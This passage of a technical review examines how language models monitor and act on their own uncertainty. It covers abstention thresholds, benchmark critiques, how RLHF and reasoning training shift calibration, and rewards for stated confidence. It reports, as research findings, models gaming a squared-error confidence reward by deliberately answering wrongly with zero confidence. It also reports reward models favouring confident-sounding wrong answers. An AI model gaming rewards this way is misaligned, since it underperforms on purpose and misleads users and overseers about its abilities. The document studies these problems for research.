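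Small changes in a prompt's wording can affect abstention much more than the confidence threshold it sets. In *Abstention Is Not Threshold Compliance*, Moon (2026) instructed 12 versions of open models with 3 to 8 billion parameters to abstain if their chance of being right was below a stated threshold. At a threshold of 75%, the models abstained on 20% of questions on average. Adding the line "Reply with only your answer, or with 'I abstain'" raised this to 91%. With that line included, raising the threshold from 50% to 90% changed abstention by less than one percentage point.

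Abstention was already so high that it had little room to rise. But without the added line, raising the threshold lowered the models' abstention by 5.5 points. Eight other open models, with up to 32 billion parameters, also barely responded to the threshold when the prompt included the line. A high abstention rate can therefore be a response to an invitation to abstain rather than to the stakes.

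Moon also tested control more directly by supplying the result of monitoring. Moon showed a model its own answer, stated the probability that this answer was correct, and asked whether to give it or abstain. At a stated probability of 70%, the model should give the answer if the threshold is 50% and withhold it if the threshold is 90%. On a scale where 0 means ignoring the threshold and 1 means following it exactly, the 12 versions averaged 0.037. Even a model that responded gradually to the stated probability could score about 0.22.

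The average rose to 0.18 when Moon posed the same choice without a question or an answer. Some of these models can therefore compare a probability with a threshold to some extent, but they largely fail to do so when deciding about their own answers. Moon found that some models' own assessment of the answer also influenced the choice, so the test does not isolate control perfectly.

Software outside the model can apply the threshold instead. Moon asked each model whether its answer was true, converted the probability of "yes" into a calibrated confidence, and kept the answer only if this confidence was above the threshold. At a threshold of 50%, this rule kept 46% of the answers, and 71% of those were right. With the added line, the models themselves answered only 7% of the questions and scored lower overall, so their confidence was more useful than their decisions suggested. At 75%, the rule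 had no clear advantage, and when Moon calibrated it on one set of trivia questions and applied it to another, it could do worse than always abstaining.

Larger models sometimes adjust to the penalty for an error. Moon cites a case study by Kalai and colleagues in which four frontier models abstained more as the threshold rose, although at thresholds of 75% and 90% they still scored lower than if they had always abstained. Google's Gemini 4 models left many questions unanswered in Artificial Analysis' tests in late 2026, so not every model still answers nearly every question. Those tests did not vary the penalty for an error, so they do not show whether the newest models adjust to it.

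### Evaluation and control in MEDLEY-BENCH

Besides abstaining, a model can exercise control by revising its view. *MEDLEY-BENCH* (Abtahi, Karbalaie and colleagues, 2026) tested this with 35 models and 130 problems from fields such as medical diagnosis and code review. Each model first gave its view and its confidence in five claims. It then reviewed its own work, and revised it again after seeing the views of eight other models and a summary of the majority position.

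Abtahi and colleagues report that larger models in the same family were better at evaluation, meaning judging the quality of reasoning, but not at control, meaning adjusting their position appropriately. Their own scores contradict this:

| Model | Evaluation | Control | Reflective updating |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 nano | 46.3 | 62.1 | 54.2 |
| GPT-4.1 mini | 61.2 | 67.1 | 60.3 |
| GPT-4.1 | 66.0 | 72.8 | 57.2 |
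| GPT-5.4 | 67.5 | 82.3 | 53.7 |
| Gemma 3n 4B | 16.7 | 9.8 | 51.2 |
| Gemma 2 9B | 38.9 | 39.6 | 53.5 |
| Gemma 3 12B | 69.7 | 76.0 | 58.5 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 72.9 | 80.1 | 57.7 |
| Gemma 4 31B | 62.3 | 69.7 | 55.1 |

Within each family, the models ranked in the same order on evaluation and control. From GPT-4.1 nano to GPT-5.4, control rose by 20 points and evaluation by 21. In the Gemma family, both rose up to the 27-billion-parameter model and fell for the newer 31-billion-parameter one.

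The two scores move together partly because of how Abtahi and colleagues built them. Other language models rated each response on ten qualities, such as whether it defended its position with evidence, and the researchers averaged groups of these ratings into four abilities. Correlations between the abilities ranged from 0.79 to 0.94 across models, so a well-written response probably scored highly on all of them. "Control" in this sense is a judgement of the model's text, and is only weak evidence of what the model did.

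Reflective updating is closer to a measure of action, because it is calculated with fixed rules from changes in the model's confidence. It does not rise steadily with model size in either family, which gives some support to the weaker claim that larger models write better about their reasoning but do not revise their confidence better. Some of the rules are debatable, however. One rewards a model for changing its confidence most on claims where the other models disagree with one another, although the model might have more reason to reconsider when most of the others agree that it is wrong.

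Most of the problems also have no single correct answer, so the benchmark cannot show whether models revise the claims they got wrong.

### Predicting failures on agent tasks

*MIRROR* (Wang, 2026) tested whether 16 models know their weaknesses and act on that knowledge in agent tasks. The tests covered eight subjects, including arithmetic, factual knowledge and social reasoning. Every model was overconfident on the 112 tasks that each combined two subjects, with average confidence above 73% but no more than 54% of answers right.

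Wang's main score for this, compositional calibration error, is harder to interpret:

error = average over tasks of (|predicted − actual accuracy on the combined task| − |predicted − actual accuracy in its main subject|)

The score ranged from 0.43 to 0.76, which Wang describes as universal failure. But if a model attempts each combined task once, its accuracy on that task can only be 0 or 1. A perfectly calibrated model that predicts a 50% chance of success would be off by 0.5 every time. Its error in the main subject, which is averaged over many questions, could still be close to zero. Much of the score could therefore arise without any miscalibration.

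In the agent tasks, a model could go ahead by itself, use a tool or defer to someone else. Wang measured failures in each model's weak subjects, broadly those where its accuracy was below its own median:

confident failure rate = parts in weak subjects that the model attempted alone and got wrong ÷ all parts in weak subjects

Accuracy correlated with this rate at −0.386, while the "MIRROR gap", which Wang treats as a measure of calibration, correlated at only about −0.10. Neither correlation supports the conclusion that awareness of errors does not help models avoid them.

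Accuracy is built into the failure rate, since a part counts as a failure only if the answer is wrong. More accurate models would fail less even if they never considered their own abilities. The MIRROR gap, for its part, does not compare confidence with accuracy:

MIRROR gap = average over subjects of |accuracy when the model also places a bet − accuracy when it answers freely|

This formula doesn't include the size of the bets. The models got more answers right when they had to bet. In a check on three models, average accuracy was 57% in free answers, 61% in a fixed format with a confidence rating and 71% with a bet. The gap therefore measures how a change of prompt affects accuracy, although Wang interprets it as overconfidence. There is little reason to expect it to predict failures by agents.

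Wang also combines the gap and the failure rate into a "knowing-doing index", which is the gap minus (1 − failure rate). The index was negative for 13 of the 16 models, which Wang interprets to mean that these models know better than they act. However, a model that never failed would also have a strongly negative index, and DeepSeek V3, with a listed failure rate of 100%, had the highest index.

The best evidence from MIRROR comes from varying what models are told about their own abilities. When they were told nothing, their average failure rate was 60.0%. Showing each model its own scores by subject left the rate essentially unchanged at 60.5%. Adding an instruction on how to use the scores lowered it to 51.4%, which still left most of the failures.

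When outside software used the scores to decide which parts to take away from the model, the failure rate fell to 14.3%. Wang presents this 76% reduction as the main result, but the software removed the parts that the failure rate counts. The model would have handled about 39% of the removed parts successfully. The success rate of the whole system, a fairer measure, rose from 37% to 48% when whoever received the removed parts got half of them right. Outside control therefore helped, but the gain was much smaller than the drop in the failure rate.

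### Finding an error and repairing it

A model that doubts its answer can also try to correct it. This requires finding the error, producing a better answer and adopting it. *AhaPro* (2026), a benchmark of changes of mind during reasoning, points out that a model may detect a conflict but fail to produce a better answer, or produce one but not adopt it.

Early results on self-correction were mixed. As *AhaPro* recounts, in 2023 Madaan and colleagues introduced Self-Refine, a method in which a model repeatedly criticises and revises its own answer. In 2024, Huang and colleagues found that self-correction without outside feedback was unreliable and could turn right answers into wrong ones. The same year, Tyen and colleagues found that models corrected more reasoning errors when told where the errors were, which suggests that finding errors was a large part of the difficulty.

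More recent work suggests that models can correct errors they don't detect. In *Decomposing LLM Self-Correction* (2026), a Claude model detected only 10.1% of its errors but corrected 29.1%. A model can reach the right answer by solving the problem again, without identifying what was wrong. Asking the model to locate its error before correcting it lowered the correction rate to 12.8%, perhaps because it often picked the wrong place.

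The most accurate model in that study, a DeepSeek model that got 94% of the problems right, corrected 16.7% of its errors, the smallest share of any model. Its errors were probably harder to correct, so this does not show that it was worse at self-correction. But a model this accurate has little to gain from checking its work. Out of 1,000 problems, it would make 60 errors and correct about ten. If it also changed more than ten of its 940 right answers (about 1%) to wrong ones, checking would make it less accurate.

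How selectively a model revises matters as much as how often. In MEDLEY-BENCH, a general request to review an analysis led five models to revise 37% of their claims on average. A checklist covering the weakest claim, the best counter-argument and any contradictions raised this to 96%. Revising nearly every claim looks more like following the request than acting on particular doubts.

Reasoning models often check their work without being asked, but the doubts they write down may not reflect what they can do. *Nudgeability* (2026) inserted sentences into the reasoning of models that could hand a question to a tool, and concluded that the models followed expressions of confidence or doubt without tracking their own competence. On one set of questions, even a neutral sentence reduced Qwen3-32B's rate of tool use by 31 percentage points, more than a sentence expressing confidence did.

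## How RLHF and reasoning training change error awareness

Post-training rewards some replies over others, which can raise a model's confidence without changing which answers it is least confident in. It can also train the model to answer even when its confidence remains low.

### How RLHF can reward confidence

RLHF usually starts with a model that has learned to follow instructions from example answers, a stage called supervised fine-tuning. Three steps follow:

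1. People compare pairs of answers to the same prompt and choose the better one in each pair.
2. Developers train a reward model, usually a second language model that gives each answer a score, to predict these choices.
3. The original model writes new answers, the reward model scores them, and a reinforcement learning algorithm makes high-scoring answers more likely.

In the second step, the reward model learns scores R that fit this formula:

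P(people prefer answer A to answer B) = σ(R(A) − R(B))

As in a probe, σ turns any number into a value between 0 and 1. If A scores 2 and B scores 1, the reward model predicts that people will prefer A 73% of the time. The formula has no term for whether an answer is true. If people cannot check a fact and choose the answer that sounds more confident, the reward model learns to give confident-sounding answers higher scores, and the third step trains the language model to produce them.

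Leng, Huang and colleagues (2024), in *Taming Overconfidence in LLMs*, tested whether reward models favour answers that state high confidence. They took pairs of answers in which one was known to be better, and added a confidence score to each answer, either high (7 to 10) or low (0 to 3). When two answers were identical except for this score, the reward models consistently scored the more confident version higher, even if the answer was the worse of its original pair. When the worse answer had high confidence and the better one had low confidence, the reward models scored the worse answer higher much more often than they had without the confidence scores.

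Preference data rarely contain numerical confidence scores, so the reward models probably generalized from something else, perhaps a preference for confident wording. Leng and colleagues did not test people, so their experiment does not show whether human raters share the bias.

### Inflated confidence and lost information

The best-known early evidence that post-training harms calibration comes from GPT-4. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025) reprints two plots that OpenAI published in 2023. On multiple-choice questions, the probabilities the pretrained model assigned to its answers closely matched how often those answers were right. After reinforcement learning, the match was clearly worse. Because the plots compare two versions of one model, they isolate the effect of post-training as a whole, but they cannot show which part of it worsened calibration.

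Kalai and colleagues also explain why pretraining tends to produce calibrated probabilities. If a model consistently gave too much probability to the texts it rated likely, scaling those probabilities down would improve its predictions, so training would tend to remove the fault. But calibration does not prevent errors. If 20% of the birthdays in the training data appear only once, their theory predicts that a pretrained model will get at least about 20% of birthdays wrong. Reinforcement learning has a different goal from prediction, so it does not tend to keep probabilities calibrated in this way.

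Conversation format may also contribute. *Calibration as a First-Class Criterion in LLM Evaluation* (2026) describes a finding by Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues that instruction-tuned models are more confident in an answer presented as their own than in the same answer from a user.

In 2023, Tian and colleagues found that using a model's stated confidence partly avoids the problem. For ChatGPT, GPT-4 and Claude, stated confidence was usually better calibrated than the probability the model assigned to its answer, often with about half the calibration error. This result compares two measures of confidence in finished models, so it does not isolate the effect of RLHF. It also covers only calibration, not how well confidence separates right answers from wrong ones. Kumaran and colleagues later found that token probabilities were slightly better than stated confidence at this in one model.

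Calibration can worsen while discrimination stays the same. Suppose a model chooses between two options, and training squares the odds of the option it already favours:

new probability = p² ÷ [p² + (1 − p)²]

Probabilities of 0.6, 0.7 and 0.9 become about 0.69, 0.84 and 0.99. If the model was perfectly calibrated before and answers equal numbers of questions at each level, its calibration error rises from 0 to about 0.11. Its AUROC2 remains 0.67 because its confidence scores still rank the answers in the same order, so remapping the scores could restore its calibration.

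Stronger inflation can destroy information if the model states its confidence in round numbers. Raising the same odds to the eighth power gives confidences of about 0.96, 0.999 and 1. A model that rounds to the nearest 10% would report 100% every time, and its AUROC2 would fall to 0.5.

With more than two options, even squaring the probabilities and renormalizing them can change how answers rank by confidence. An answer at 0.50 against a single alternative at 0.50 stays at 0.50, but an answer at 0.45 against eleven alternatives at 0.05 each rises to 0.88, overtaking the first.

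### What RLHF did to stated confidence

Leng and colleagues measured calibration and discrimination in supervised fine-tuned versions of Llama 3 8B and Mistral 7B, before and after RLHF. They conclude that ordinary RLHF worsens both, but their figures for Llama do not support this. Across six sets of questions, each answered with and without written reasoning, RLHF lowered Llama's calibration error in nine of the 12 comparisons. Its discrimination, measured by AUROC2, rose in six and fell in six. For Mistral, calibration error changed by at most 0.014 on the questions about mathematics, science and common sense.

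RLHF reduced Llama's calibration error mainly by making the model more accurate. On mathematics problems with written reasoning, accuracy rose from 55% to 74%, while calibration error fell from 0.44 to 0.26. Accuracy and calibration error add up to about 1 both before and after RLHF, as happens when a model reports nearly full confidence in every answer. Llama was therefore already far too confident before RLHF, and its accuracy rose towards that level of confidence.

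A variant of the experiment gives better evidence that the reward model's bias does harm. In ordinary RLHF, the training prompts did not ask for confidence, so the reward model had no scores to favour. In the variant, Leng and colleagues added a request for a confidence score to a quarter of the single-turn prompts and kept the same reward model. These are the results for Llama on science questions answered without written reasoning:

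| Training | Accuracy | Calibration error | AUROC2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Supervised fine-tuning only | 87.3% | 0.093 | 0.607 |
| Ordinary RLHF | 91.1% | 0.068 | 0.651 |
| RLHF with stated confidence | 90.4% | 0.096 | 0.505 |

The last model was almost as accurate as the second, but its confidence had become useless for finding errors. Its accuracy and calibration error again add up to almost exactly 1, so it must have reported full confidence on nearly every question. Adding stated confidence to RLHF raised calibration error in nine of the 12 Llama comparisons and lowered AUROC2 in nine. The reward model's bias can therefore worsen discrimination as well as calibration, at least when training rewards the confidence scores themselves.

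Leng and colleagues also tried to correct the bias. In one method, they removed the confidence score from an answer before the reward model judged it, then adjusted the reward:

adjusted reward = reward + 2 × (reward − recent average) × (confidence − 0.5)

An answer that scores 0.5 above the recent average gains 0.4 if the model was 90% confident, and loses 0.4 if it was 10% confident. These adjustments are reversed for an answer 0.5 below the average. The method lowered Llama's calibration error in all 12 comparisons with ordinary RLHF, but raised AUROC2 in only seven. On common-sense questions answered without written reasoning, calibration error fell from 0.173 to 0.046, while AUROC2 went only from 0.582 to 0.584. The model learned a more suitable level of confidence without becoming better at telling which of its answers were wrong.

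### Why right-or-wrong grading rewards guessing

RLHF can make a model sound too sure, but Kalai and colleagues argue that models also keep giving confident false answers because most tests reward guessing over abstaining. Of ten popular benchmarks they examined, nine graded answers only as right or wrong and gave no credit for "I don't know". The tenth might give partial credit for it, but its grading rules could still rank abstaining below an answer rated fair despite containing false claims.

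If a right answer earns one point and a wrong answer or an abstention earns nothing, a guess with probability p of being right earns p points on average. Guessing therefore beats abstaining whenever p is above zero. Even guessing someone's birthday at random, with a chance of about 1 in 365 of being right, scores higher on average than saying "I don't know."

When a wrong answer carries a penalty of λ, as in Wang and colleagues' tests, a model should answer only if its probability of being right, p, is greater than λ ÷ (1 + λ). Kalai and colleagues propose telling the model to answer only if its confidence is above a threshold t, and setting the penalty at t ÷ (1 − t), which makes answering worthwhile exactly when p is greater than t. For a threshold of 75%, this formula gives a penalty of 3, but Kalai and colleagues print 2, which corresponds to a threshold of about 67%.

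Stating the threshold has an advantage over hiding the penalty because one model could then do best at every threshold by adjusting how often it abstains. But Wang et al. and Moon found that many current models barely respond to stated penalties or thresholds. New instructions are therefore unlikely to be enough unless developers also use the penalized scores to train models or choose which ones to release.

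The argument is a better explanation of why models seldom abstain than of why they poorly discriminate between their right and wrong answers. Under right-or-wrong grading, a model that always answers loses nothing by being internally more confident in its right answers than in its wrong ones. The incentive therefore discourages control (acting on uncertainty) but not monitoring (detecting it). The argument also assumes that benchmark scores influence how developers train their models, which is plausible but indirect. In reinforcement learning on checkable answers, the influence is direct because the same grading rule is the reward.

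### Reinforcement learning on checkable answers

Software can check the answers to many mathematics and programming problems, so developers can use correctness as the reward instead of a model of people's preferences. In a common method, group relative policy optimization (GRPO), the language model attempts each problem several times, and the algorithm makes attempts with above-average rewards more likely and below-average ones less likely.

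In a hypothetical example, a model attempts a hard problem ten times. It answers correctly once, answers wrongly seven times and says "I don't know" twice. If only the right answer earns a point, the average reward is 0.1. The right answer is 0.9 above the average, while the wrong answers and the abstentions are 0.1 below it, so training discourages both equally. If each wrong answer instead loses a point, the average falls to −0.6. The abstentions are then 0.6 above the average and the wrong answers 0.4 below it, so training encourages the model to abstain.

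In *Beyond Binary Rewards*, Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025) report that training with right-or-wrong rewards often worsens calibration and makes models give more wrong answers in subjects outside the training data. They therefore added a reward for calibrated confidence, which improved calibration along with accuracy.

Such a reward can still leave a model worse at recognising its errors. *On the Pitfalls of Verbalized Confidence Priors for Calibrating Large Reasoning Models* (2026) tested three methods of this kind on mathematics. Calibration error fell during training, but so did AUROC2. The models produced only a few different confidence values for each question, so the algorithm had few to select from. When the models first had supervised training on calibrated confidence, they produced about twice as many values, and both calibration and discrimination improved.

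### Comparing versions of one model

The cleanest way to isolate the effect of a training method is to train copies of one model on the same problems with different methods. Comparing successive checkpoints of one model can isolate a stage of training, though each stage usually brings new data as well as a new method. Comparing OpenAI's o1 with GPT-4o can't isolate the effect of training, because the two products may differ in other ways.

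Few studies cleanly compare models before and after post-training, and Liu and colleagues conclude in their survey that its effect on metacognition is not yet well established. Cacioli compared base and instruct versions of Llama 3 and found no consistent effect.

Xie, Liu and Yao (2026), in *Know When You're Wrong*, trained copies of Qwen3-4B-Instruct in three ways on the same data. One copy had supervised fine-tuning and another had GRPO. The third had direct preference optimization (DPO), which learns from preferences without a separate reward model. For multiple-choice questions, Xie and colleagues measured confidence by the probability of the chosen option. For open questions, they asked the model whether its answer was correct and used the probability of "yes". These are the averages over seven tasks:

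| Training | Accuracy | AUROC2 | Calibration error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 78.2% | 0.806 | 0.163 |
| Supervised fine-tuning | 82.0% | 0.879 | 0.034 |
| GRPO | 80.6% | 0.809 | 0.135 |
| DPO | 81.3% | 0.785 | 0.117 |

In Xie and colleagues' experiment, GRPO left discrimination (AUROC2) almost unchanged and slightly lowered calibration error, a decrease they attribute to higher accuracy. DPO lowered AUROC2 a little, mostly because of a drop from 0.773 to 0.629 on school mathematics problems. They nevertheless conclude that both reinforcement learning and DPO make confidence less reliable. The starting model had already been trained with reinforcement learning, so the experiment measures the effect of further training, not of the original training.

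Supervised fine-tuning clearly improved both measures in this experiment. Xie and colleagues attribute this to the goal of fine-tuning, which, like that of pretraining, is to match the frequencies in the training data. But their data also included practice at judging whether answers were correct, so the result may not apply to ordinary supervised training. *Confident in a Confidence Score* (2026) tested 216 combinations of model, dataset and confidence measure. Between the first and last rounds of supervised fine-tuning, calibration worsened in 110 of them, about half, as one would expect if training had no consistent effect. Only two of those declines were statistically significant.

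Another experiment by Xie and colleagues illustrates the difference between calibration and discrimination in practice. A model answered trivia questions and looked up documents whenever its confidence was below a threshold. Raising the threshold from 0.1 to 0.9 increased the starting model's lookup rate only from 25% to 31%, because nearly all its confidence scores were close to 0 or 1. After supervised fine-tuning, the same change raised the rate from under 2% to 84%, so an operator could use the threshold to control how often the model looked things up.

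The starting model's confidence was still useful for deciding which questions to look up. With a threshold of 0.01, it looked up 21.5% of questions and gained 7.9 percentage points of accuracy. The fine-tuned model looked up 19.4% and gained 8.3 points. In practice, the models therefore differed mostly in how confident they were overall, rather than in how they ranked questions by confidence.

### Confidence before and after reasoning

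The effect of training also depends on when researchers measure confidence. In *Post-Training Shifts Confidence*, Li, Du and colleagues (2026) trained three copies of Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on the same mixture of mathematics problems. The first copy imitated correct solutions written by a stronger model. The second learned through reinforcement learning with a right-or-wrong reward. The third wrote its own solutions and learned to match the stronger model's token probabilities, a method called on-policy distillation.

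Before the models began to reason, Li and colleagues measured how concentrated their predictions were for the first token of the solution. They then calculated the chance that a problem the model could solve had a higher score than one it could not, where "solve" meant that the most common answer over many attempts was right. After the models had finished, Li and colleagues compared an ordinary majority vote among all attempts with a vote among the 10% of attempts with the highest confidence. If confidence identifies good solutions, the smaller vote should be more accurate. The averages over four sets of problems were:

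| Training | AUROC before reasoning | Majority vote | Vote among most confident 10% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 0.594 | 46.2% | 46.4% |
| Imitation of solutions | 0.526 | 59.8% | 54.4% |
| Reinforcement learning | 0.320 | 57.4% | 62.8% |
| On-policy distillation | 0.644 | 58.5% | 53.5% |

The model trained with reinforcement learning had the worst score before reasoning and was the only one to improve clearly afterwards. Its confidence was nearly the same for correct and incorrect attempts at first, then diverged once it had committed to an approach. The distilled model's confidence was informative early on, but towards the end it was more confident in wrong attempts than in right ones. The model trained by imitation kept a fairly steady confidence gap between right and wrong attempts throughout, which was useful for stopping bad attempts early. On one set of competition problems,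 stopping its low-confidence attempts until only 30% of the computation remained raised its accuracy from 19% to 27%.

The reinforcement learning model's score of 0.320 is below 0.5, which means that the order is reversed. Reversing it again would give 0.680, the best of the four, so the low score does not mean that the model had no information about difficulty before reasoning. However, the measure covers only one token. A model that has learned to open its solutions with the same phrase could have highly concentrated predictions there for reasons unrelated to its chance of success.

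The gain after reasoning is also uneven. On AIME 2025, a competition with 30 problems, accuracy rose by 11.4 points, or three to four problems. It rose by 3.5 points on the largest set, which has 500 problems, and didn't rise at all on another. The experiment still isolates the training method unusually well, and it doesn't support a general claim that reinforcement learning makes models less aware of their errors.

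Results with other reasoning models suggest the opposite. Liu and colleagues describe a study by Sha and colleagues in which long reasoning made models more accurate but worse at judging their answers, and training small models on a large model's reasoning reduced their discrimination. The study used only digit-manipulation tasks. The finding about small models is consistent with what Li and colleagues found late in their distilled model's solutions.

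### Abstention after reasoning training

A model whose confidence helps predict whether it is right may still answer questions it should decline. *AbstentionBench* (Kirichenko, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2025) contains over 35,000 unanswerable questions from 20 datasets. Some have no known answer, some assume something false, and some leave out essential details. For example, one question asks how much of a drug to give a dog at 5 milligrams per kilogram, without giving the dog's weight. Kirichenko and colleagues made some of the mathematics questions by deleting everything before the final question in ordinary problems.

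Two reasoning models abstained 24% less on average than the instruction-tuned models they were built from, even in mathematics and science, where reasoning training is most intensive. The reasoning models often invented missing information, and sometimes gave a definite answer after expressing uncertainty in their reasoning.

These pairs isolate reasoning training fairly well, but not reinforcement learning. Both reasoning models, s1.1 and DeepSeek R1 Distill Llama 70B, learned by imitating solutions written by another reasoning model, so right-or-wrong rewards could have reduced their abstention only indirectly, through the model they imitated. The scores are also somewhat uncertain because a small language model judged whether each reply was an abstention. It agreed with people on 88% of a sample of replies, but these all came from GPT-4o and Llama 3.1 70B, and the small model might make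 more mistakes on replies from reasoning models.

Kirichenko and colleagues also tested successive checkpoints of Tülu 3, an open family of models built on Llama 3.1 and post-trained with supervised fine-tuning, then DPO, then reinforcement learning on checkable answers. Post-training as a whole made the models more accurate and more likely to abstain when they should, except on questions that left out necessary context. But the last stage reduced abstention. This is the most direct evidence that reinforcement learning on checkable answers discourages models from abstaining, as expected from the argument about guessing.

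They also found that when they let the same reasoning model use more tokens, its accuracy on reasoning tasks rose substantially, but it generally became less likely to abstain. Training cannot explain this because the model had not changed, so the result is good evidence that answering well and abstaining appropriately can vary separately.

Declining an unanswerable question is different from noticing one's own mistake. A reader needs no medical knowledge to see that the question about the dog leaves out its weight. Reasoning training could make a model worse at declining unanswerable questions but better at recognising a failed calculation, which would reconcile these results with those of the reinforcement learning model in Li and colleagues' experiment. Not all reasoning models commit to answers too readily, since DeepSeek R1 withdrew nearly all its answers in Cacioli's battery.

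*Answering the Unanswerable Is to Err Knowingly* (2025) concludes that large reasoning models can often recognise that a question has no answer but still fail to abstain. A two-stage method that needed no retraining made them abstain much more often without harming their reasoning. The method should have helped much less if the models had been unable to recognise unanswerable questions.

How well a model abstains may depend more on what its training rewards than on reasoning itself. *Rewarding Efficient Reasoning Improves Abstention on Underspecified Tasks in Reasoning Models* (2026) compared seven reasoning models with their instruction-tuned versions and attributed the reasoning models' weaker abstention to reasoning training. These models wrote at least as much about unanswerable questions as about answerable ones, even though more reasoning could not supply the missing information. Further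 training that rewarded efficient reasoning improved abstention in models with 4 to 8 billion parameters.

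## Training models to predict their own errors

Rewarding a model only for correct answers gives it no reason to report its doubts, so several groups have trained models to predict their own success. The predictions usually score better after training, but the model might have learned only to report how strongly it favours an answer, or which topics it does badly on. Neither would expose a confident error on a topic the model usually handles well.

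### Ten models that learned to predict their accuracy

Yax, Palminteri and Oudeyer (2026), in *LLMs Learn different forms of metacognition*, studied what ten small open models learn from this kind of training. The models answered multiple-choice questions on science, medicine and arithmetic, with four or ten options, without written reasoning. The researchers defined a model's accuracy on a question as the probability it gave to the correct option. They then trained a probe, together with a small set of extra weights inside the model, to predict this accuracy before the model answered. They tested the predictions on topics left out of the training, such as philosophy and ophthalmology.

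Before training, the confidence the models stated in words had almost no relation to their accuracy, with an average correlation of 0.04. After training, the correlation was 0.73, and it rose for every model on every set of questions. Correlation ignores the overall level of confidence, so the models improved at discrimination, not just calibration. But the comparison favors the training, because it compares a percentage written by an untrained model with the output of a trained probe. A tougher baseline would be the untrained model's output consistency, which anyone with access to its probabilities can calculate.

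The extra weights leave a model unable to answer questions, so the original version has to answer them. Training therefore could not change how well the models answered.

### Accuracy and output consistency

Yax and colleagues compared the trained confidence with accuracy and with output consistency, which they define as:

consistency = 1 − H ÷ log M

M is the number of options and H is the entropy of the model's probabilities over them. Consistency is 0 if the model spreads its probability evenly and 1 if it puts all of it on one option, right or wrong.

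Suppose a model puts 97% on one wrong option out of four and 1% on each of the others. Its accuracy, measured as the probability it gives the correct option, is 0.01. Its consistency, measured as one minus the entropy divided by log 4, is 1 − 0.168 ÷ 1.386, or about 0.88. A confidence report based on consistency would therefore be high even though the model favors a wrong answer.

Trained confidence often tracked how consistently a model answered more closely than how accurately it answered. When Qwen3.5-9B was trained on medical questions and tested on new medical topics, its confidence correlated at 0.94 with consistency and 0.81 with accuracy. Plotted against accuracy, its confidence formed a U. Confidence was high where the model gave the correct option nearly all its probability and lower where it split its probability between options. It rose again on many questions where accuracy was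 close to zero, because the model consistently chose a wrong option.

The trained model also never predicted an accuracy below 25%, although its real accuracy was often lower. A simple calculation helps to explain this. If a model has no information about the correct option beyond its own probabilities, and treats them as calibrated, its best prediction of its accuracy is the sum of their squares:

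predicted accuracy = p₁² + p₂² + p₃² + p₄²

The sum is 0.94 in the example above, and its minimum is 0.25, when all four probabilities are equal. To predict less than 25%, the model would need evidence that its most probable option was wrong, and it could have used that evidence to choose a different option. Without other evidence, it is therefore sensible for the model to base its prediction on consistency. Yax and colleagues similarly point out that a model may be as confident in a false belief as in a true one, and may then be unable to tell them apart.

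On arithmetic, the pattern reversed, with Qwen3.5-9B's confidence correlating more strongly with accuracy (0.99) than with consistency (0.84). The test questions were easy multiplications, and the training questions included harder multiplications and easy additions, so the two sets were much more similar than philosophy and physics are.

### What the models learned first, and what transferred

To find out whether similarity to the training questions mattered, Yax and colleagues tested every trained model on all the sets of questions. When models were trained on arithmetic, their confidence tracked accuracy on arithmetic but consistency on science and medicine. When they were trained on science or medicine, their confidence tracked consistency on every set. Confidence also tended to be closer to consistency on questions further from the training data (a correlation of 0.49).

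The models also learned to track consistency before accuracy. On science and medicine, their confidence followed consistency early in training, on both training and test questions. With more training, it followed accuracy almost perfectly on the training questions, but not on the new topics. The models had apparently learned how well they did on particular questions, which did not help with unfamiliar ones. On arithmetic, the early phase in which confidence followed consistency was very short.

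Yax and colleagues interpret consistency as a first-person signal, available from the model's own state, and accuracy as third-person knowledge, learned from the model's record as an observer might learn it. The claim about consistency is well supported. When they retrained the models with the probe halfway through the network, far from the final probabilities, confidence still followed consistency on science and medicine, so the probe was not just copying the output.

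The third-person account of arithmetic is less certain. Knowing that a model is weak at multiplication does not explain how the network could predict the model's accuracy on individual multiplications with a correlation of 0.99. The training may instead have taught the network to multiply. It had to predict the original model's probability for the correct option, which would be much easier after working out which option was correct. The network might finish this calculation only in its later layers, which would fit the finding that confidence at the halfway probe no longer followed accuracy better than consistency on arithmetic. The link with distance also nearly vanished at that probe (0.07), which suggests that the link depended largely on the arithmetic questions.

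### Why honest confidence earns the highest reward

Yax and colleagues trained a probe, but developers usually want the model to state its confidence itself. Reinforcement learning can teach this with a proper scoring rule, a reward whose average is highest when the stated confidence equals the true chance of being right. The squared-error rule, also called the Brier score, is the most common:

reward = −(q − c)²

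Here q is the stated confidence and c is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. If the true chance of being right is p, the average reward is:

−p(1 − q)² − (1 − p)q² = −(q − p)² − p(1 − p)

The model's average score depends on its stated confidence q only through the term −(q − p)², where p is its chance of being right, so the score is highest when q equals p. A model with a 70% chance of being right scores −0.21 on average if it reports 70%, −0.25 if it reports 50% and −0.30 if it reports 100%.

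The remaining term, −p(1 − p), depends on the answer, so a model can earn more by answering wrongly on purpose. An honest attempt at a question with a 30% chance of success earns −0.21 on average, whereas a deliberately wrong answer with zero confidence earns 0. Tan, Lin and colleagues (2026) showed in *On the effectiveness of reward functions in reinforcement learning for confidence calibration* that models learn to exploit this. When they trained Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct on mathematics, it got 95% of the easy problems right with a reward for correctness, but only 0.03% with a reward based on squared error alone. Some models trained with such rewards replied "Unknown" with a confidence of 0.

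Damani and colleagues avoid the problem by adding one point for a right answer:

reward = c − (q − c)²

An honest model now scores p − p(1 − p) = p² on average. This score rises with p, so the model does best by giving the answer most likely to be right and reporting its true chance of being correct.

The relative weight of the correctness reward and the squared-error penalty matters. If the penalty counts double, a model that tries to answer correctly and accurately reports its chance p of being right scores p(2p − 1) on average. This is negative when p is below one half, so deliberate failure again scores better on hard questions. Tan and colleagues tested this on reading questions from which they had removed some of the source texts. Compared with a reward for correctness alone, the doubled penalty lowered accuracy from 21% to 10% on the hardest questions and from 63% to 53% on the easiest.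 With equal weights, accuracy hardly changed. The incentive to fail does not always change a model's behaviour. The doubled penalty did no harm on one set of mathematics problems, but it cut accuracy to almost zero on another.

Tan and colleagues also connect these rewards to the penalties that Kalai and colleagues proposed, which depend on a confidence threshold t. If a model answers only when its stated confidence exceeds t, the reward used by Damani and colleagues is a weighted average of its scores under these penalties over all thresholds, with weight 2(1 − t). Training on this reward therefore in effect trains the model for every penalty at once.

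### What calibration rewards achieved

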